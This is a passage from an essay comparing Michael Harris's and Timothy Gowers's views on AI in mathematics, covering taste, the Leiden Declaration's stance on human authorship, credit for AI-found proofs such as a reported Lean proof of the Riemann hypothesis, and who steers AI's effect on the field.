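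In the comments on Woit's post, the mathematician Peter Shor proposed a test of taste. He is struck by how often a theorem from one field turns out to be exactly the tool another field needs, and he suspects this happens because the people in the first field had good taste. He asked whether it would continue if computers chose the directions of research. His test favours Gowers in one way, because whether a theorem is useful elsewhere doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of its beauty. But it often takes many years to find out whether a theorem is useful. Another commenter, Eric Lehman, thought machines might do better than people, because a model trained on far more mathematics than anyone could read may be better at predicting what will be useful.

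By 2026 Gowers had doubts about how mathematicians make these judgements. The Leiden Declaration refers to "proper evaluation" of work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance. According to Harris, Gowers worried that such evaluation inevitably rests on the opinions of influential mathematicians. This is close to what Harris meant by "Self-perpetuating!" in 2021. Gowers's worry makes it harder to say whose judgements a machine ought to learn from, but it doesn't refute the claim that interest has an objective side, because influential people can be wrong about objective matters.

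Gowers's lecture is a good answer to the claim that machines can never recognize interesting mathematics, but Harris's main doubt is whether they could share its value. In 2021 he asked whether mathematics is a means to some end that a competent machine might reach as well as a person, or a human practice that people pursue for its own sake, and whether machines could ever share its value if it is the latter. A program might predict perfectly which theorems mathematicians will find interesting without being interested in any of them. That would be enough for finding proofs. But in remarks he prepared for the symposium, Harris described mathematics as "a complex way of life", which he contrasted with producing theorems for a hypothetical market, and being able to pick the right theorems doesn't by itself make a machine a participant in that way of life.

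## Why does Harris reject the future that Gowers expects for mathematicians?

In a 1999 essay, *Rough Structure and Classification*, Gowers predicted that machines would take over proving theorems, leaving mathematicians to use the machines well and find interesting applications for them. According to Silicon Reckoner, he thought this very likely, though it didn't make him "feel particularly happy".

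Gowers's forecast was also hopeful. According to The Decoder, in 2000 he predicted a "golden age". In April 2026 a team at Carnegie Mellon cited that prediction after solving an open problem in Ramsey theory with automated search, code from language models and formal checking. But in G-Research's *An interview with Sir Timothy Gowers*, he says that automatic theorem proving might, in the extreme case, put mathematicians "out of business". By July 2026 he expected AI to surpass people eventually at every part of mathematics, including posing problems and formulating definitions. He thought this might take only two or three years, though with luck people could go on doing interesting work with AI for quite a bit longer.

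### Mathematics without mathematicians

Harris concedes that mathematicians don't strictly disappear in this forecast, because somebody still operates the machines, but he says the difference doesn't matter for his purposes. His June 2026 Boston Review essay, *Knowledge Collapse*, helps explain why. In it he describes mathematicians as people for whom working out the reasons behind mathematical facts feels like playing. Someone who asks a machine for proofs and looks for ways to use them may have a good job, but the machine does the part that Harris regards as mathematics.

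Harris calls a mathematics without mathematicians logically absurd because he views mathematics as a human practice, which can't exist without people to carry it out. He admits that he can't derive this view from anything more basic. Human beings might never have existed, he writes, so their existence implies nothing necessary about mathematics unless one already assumes that mathematics is something people do. He adds that his argument also depends on how human society organizes its economy.

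This makes the argument weaker than the word "absurd" suggests. Gowers could agree to reserve the name "mathematics" for what people do and still expect machines to prove the theorems, so the definition can't protect mathematicians' jobs.

Harris makes a stronger point when he asks, almost in passing, why an autonomous AI would want to be a mathematician rather than a TikTok influencer or a ballet dancer. At present AI systems work on number theory because people want them to. In his June essay Harris argues that technology companies want this partly for the prestige, which attracts investment, and partly because they see mathematics as a step towards AI that can do any intellectual work. If he is right about their motives, the companies might lose interest in mathematics once they succeed at it, and somebody would still have to care about the answers.

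### Must an author be human?

Harris and Gowers's most direct exchange concerned the Leiden Declaration, which grew out of a workshop they both attended in September 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that 16 researchers from 15 universities published it the following June. Harris was one of them. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026), he complained that claims about AI, amplified by the industry's publicity, distort the image of a discipline "whose primary goal is to expand human understanding".

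By the end of July, more than 3,300 people had signed the Declaration and the International Mathematical Union had endorsed it. Gowers hadn't signed, though he was glad it existed and agreed with almost all of its eleven recommendations for individual mathematicians. His main doubt was about "Affirm the humanity of authorship", which reserves credit and responsibility for people, not automated systems.

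Gowers imagines an AI that reads the literature by itself, solves many of the problems it finds there, and formalizes its solutions, so that nobody seriously doubts they are correct. He argues that a person would then have nothing to take credit or responsibility for. In case the proofs are hard to follow, he also imagines a language model that explains them well, in as much detail as each reader wants. He asks whether we should resist such a future, and if so, why.

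Gowers thought a real case had already arisen. In 1946 Paul Erdős considered how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number can grow only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this. Gowers acknowledges that the model used some highly non-trivial human mathematics, and that other people explained its proof wonderfully. But nobody has credited the solution itself to a person, and he thinks nobody should. Tom Hales, who also declined to sign, cited the same case when Harris ran into him that summer.

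Harris takes Gowers to be arguing that an AI could be an author. Gowers suggests only that theorems might one day have no connection with particular mathematicians, and that this might be no worse than most stars having no name. The difference affects one of Harris's main examples, a gigantic pile of blocks that falls over and happens to spell out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Harris says the pile isn't the author, because an author must intend to be one. That seems right, but nobody else is the author of that proof either. The example therefore fits Gowers's suggestion at least as well as it fits the Declaration, whose drafters want the credit to go to people.

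Intention is also a doubtful test. Trobaugh, whom Thomason named as co-author after his dream, was dead and can't have intended to write the paper. People may also intend to obtain a theorem and contribute nothing to it. In the spring of 2026 Gowers gave some open problems in number theory to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which significantly improved a known bound in under two hours. According to The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research*, Gowers put his own mathematical contribution at zero.

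Harris presents his argument about intention as a personal analysis. His main claim is that authorship is a social convention and that mathematicians will decide politically who counts as an author. He takes examples from the historian Peter Galison's work on particle physics. In 1988 the team behind a detector at Stanford decided that every physicist in the collaboration would be an author of its physics papers, and that the first paper should list the engineers too. In 1994 a team at Fermilab required its authors to spend twelve hours a week on work related to the experiment. When a reader of Silicon Reckoner asked how to cite results produced by AI, Harris likewise replied that the journal's choice of author should settle the question.

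A case from mathematics supports him even better. Alexeev and Mixon (2025), in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, solved an Erdős problem with a $1,000 prize and had a language model generate the formal verification. Some versions of the paper list ChatGPT and Lean as authors, but the version on arXiv doesn't, because the preprint server's policy is against listing them. The work was the same, so only the rules can explain the difference in authorship.

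But mathematicians consider authorship when they decide whom to hire or whom to ask about a proof, so a convention that put a person's name on a proof no person had found would mislead them. OpenAI makes a similar objection in a statement that Harris quotes, though the company has an interest in crediting its own systems. Even the Fermilab rule was an attempt to track who had done the work, though the number twelve may be arbitrary. Harris is right that logic alone can't determine the rule, but facts about who did what can be reasons for or against it.

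On responsibility, Harris points to the Bhopal disaster in India, where a Union Carbide tank leaked poisonous gas. Courts spent decades considering who was responsible for the deaths and injuries, and nobody suggested the tank was at fault. The analogy exposes a gap in Gowers's thought experiment. A proof assistant can't confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so somebody still has to vouch for that. However, the analogy doesn't settle who deserves credit, because a person may have to answer for a machine's proof without deserving admiration for it, much as an editor answers for an article somebody else wrote.

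The Declaration's drafters have better support for their claim that AI can obscure the human labour behind a result. In September 2026 two teams using AI announced results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Both relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Quanta Magazine reports that Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes prize problem, considers those two the heroes of the story. Smithsonian magazine wrote that it was still uncertain who, or what, would get the credit. But Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's groundwork deserves the citations and prizes that mathematicians normally give for such work, and it hardly justifies naming them as authors of a proof they didn't find.

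### What would be lost?

Gowers admits that the future he imagines would take much of the fun out of mathematics, and that he would be sad to lose a way of life that has sustained him for forty years. But he finds it hard to argue that everyone should avoid an easier way of solving problems because a tiny fraction of the world's population gets huge pleasure from solving them the slow way.

Harris gives pleasure much more weight. *Knowledge Collapse* opens with the mathematician Stefaan Vaes, who told the Queen of Belgium that people choose his profession "because we like it". Harris therefore sees mathematics as one of the few remaining examples of unalienated labour, a Marxist term for work that belongs to the people who do it. He contrasts it with an offer his department received in January 2026 from a company called Handshake AI, which would pay senior researchers $185 to $400 an hour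 to help train a model. The results would belong to whichever firm had commissioned the project.

Gowers assumes in his objection that the rest of the world is waiting for the theorems. Harris denies this in the case of the Riemann hypothesis, writing that computers had already confirmed it so thoroughly that the evidence was as good as a proof for all commercial purposes. A proof could still add understanding, but not if it came from a faster method that left nobody with any. This is a good reply for the purest parts of mathematics but a poor one where somebody needs the theorem for a practical purpose. It also changes the subject from the pleasure mathematicians take in their work to the understanding they get from it.

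The two men largely agree on the value of that understanding. Gowers's main worry about AI is that it could destroy mathematical culture. He imagines a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. The literature would survive, but nobody would know what to do with it, and reviving the tradition would take decades. AI could have a similar effect if people no longer felt motivated to spend years becoming experts. After a decade or two, there might be far more mathematics on record but no community that understood it. Gowers thinks we should try very hard to resist this.

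Harris takes the phrase "knowledge collapse" from a paper by Daron Acemoglu and other economists. In their model, excessive reliance on AI agents can eventually destroy all human knowledge. Harris sees a more immediate risk that plausible but unreliable papers will overwhelm peer review. (Gowers, who has long disliked the journal system, would count its breakdown as a benefit.) Harris also fears that companies will replace the shared culture of mathematics with an "ersatz" one that they can sell. He describes mathematics as a gift economy with no trade secrets, whereas the companies use commercial secrecy and non-disclosure agreements to hide how they train their systems.

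Gowers's and Harris's fears have different causes. The loss that Gowers describes could happen even if AI were free, open and always right, because people might still see no point in the years of study. The dangers that Harris describes don't require such good AI, since a mediocre system can flood the journals and a company can be secretive about it.

Gowers would give up much of the ownership of results to save mathematical culture. If one person gets a language model to solve an important problem at the first attempt, and another works out the ideas and explains them to everyone else, he wants most of the credit to go to the one who explains. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) recounts that Terence Tao has similarly argued that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being first and more on "proof digestion".

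That idea faced a severe test on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI system Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code, according to Yates (2026) in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The Lean community certified it within a day, but no human has read it through. In June, Harris had written that many mathematicians dreaded a million-line proof of the hypothesis as the defeat of human understanding. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. He called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as quoted by Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

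Part of Gowers's thought experiment has therefore come true, since there is no serious doubt that the proof is correct. The experiment also has a language model explain the solution well, which had not happened by the end of November, when, as Kevin Buzzard put it, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In the announcement of the proof, which Borretti (2026) quotes in *Re: Riemann*, Alpöge says he guided the work to the right setting but Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Listing him as the sole author would satisfy the Declaration but leave out much of what he says happened.

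The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that this isn't a proof, because a proof must be intelligible and give people insight. Their argument resembles Harris's about mathematics and has a similar limit, since the code settles whether the hypothesis is true even if we refuse to call it a proof.

Gowers's explainers would have plenty to do here, if anyone will reward them. Chu (2026), in *We are materially and tactically in a bad position*, objects that mathematics has no established way to reward people for digesting one another's work, let alone the output of companies' private models. Gowers himself also recognises that a future ChatGPT might write the ideal textbook for each reader, and that people would then learn mathematics for their private satisfaction and lose it as a collective endeavour. If so, his change in the rules for credit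 would only delay that loss.

### Who decides?

Harris objects to the way mathematicians talk about AI. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, he was frustrated to hear speakers treat it as a "massive exogenous force". He thinks AI results from decisions by a tiny group of extremely rich and powerful people. Another Silicon Reckoner post that month compares this habit to talking about the weather. The same complaint applies to Gowers's post on the Declaration. Gowers would have preferred slower progress but sees no practical way to slow it down, and he recommends facing up to the changes "that are being thrust upon us". Harris quotes the phrase and inserts "by AI" after it.

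Yet Gowers also believes that mathematicians have a lot of power. He doubts that a company could use its money to persuade them that dull results are important. Instead, he says, mathematicians tend to point out something a system can't do, and the company feels challenged to make the system do it. This influence works against his wish for slower progress, because each criticism gives the companies their next target.

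Harris cites MathInc, a company that used AI to finish a problem mathematicians had spent years on. Jeremy Avigad confronted the company's Jesse Han at a meeting and said that its behaviour "wasn't good for anybody". Han said that such reactions had "hardened my resolve" to formalize all of mathematics. The case shows that disapproval doesn't stop a determined company, but it doesn't refute Gowers's narrower point, since MathInc didn't need to change anyone's mind about which mathematics is interesting.

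The Declaration insists that mathematicians have a choice about whether and how to use AI, and Harris reads this as optimism. As evidence he mentions small projects that bypass the commercial products, including one that used a hundred-line learning algorithm produced on a laptop. He has also considered forbidding anyone to formalize his future articles, an idea Hales called irresponsible. Harris knew he couldn't enforce the ban, but he wanted to show that human decisions about the future of mathematics are at least conceivable.

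Harris's two political claims are in tension, however. He says that the future of mathematics is a matter of choice, but also that the industry has structural and legal advantages over mathematicians. If both are true, the people he distrusts may make the choice, and Gowers's forecast could come true without AI being beyond human control, like the weather. Harris is himself tempted by the technology. He has thought of interesting questions that he believes current models could answer, but he would have to overcome his "moral repugnance" first.
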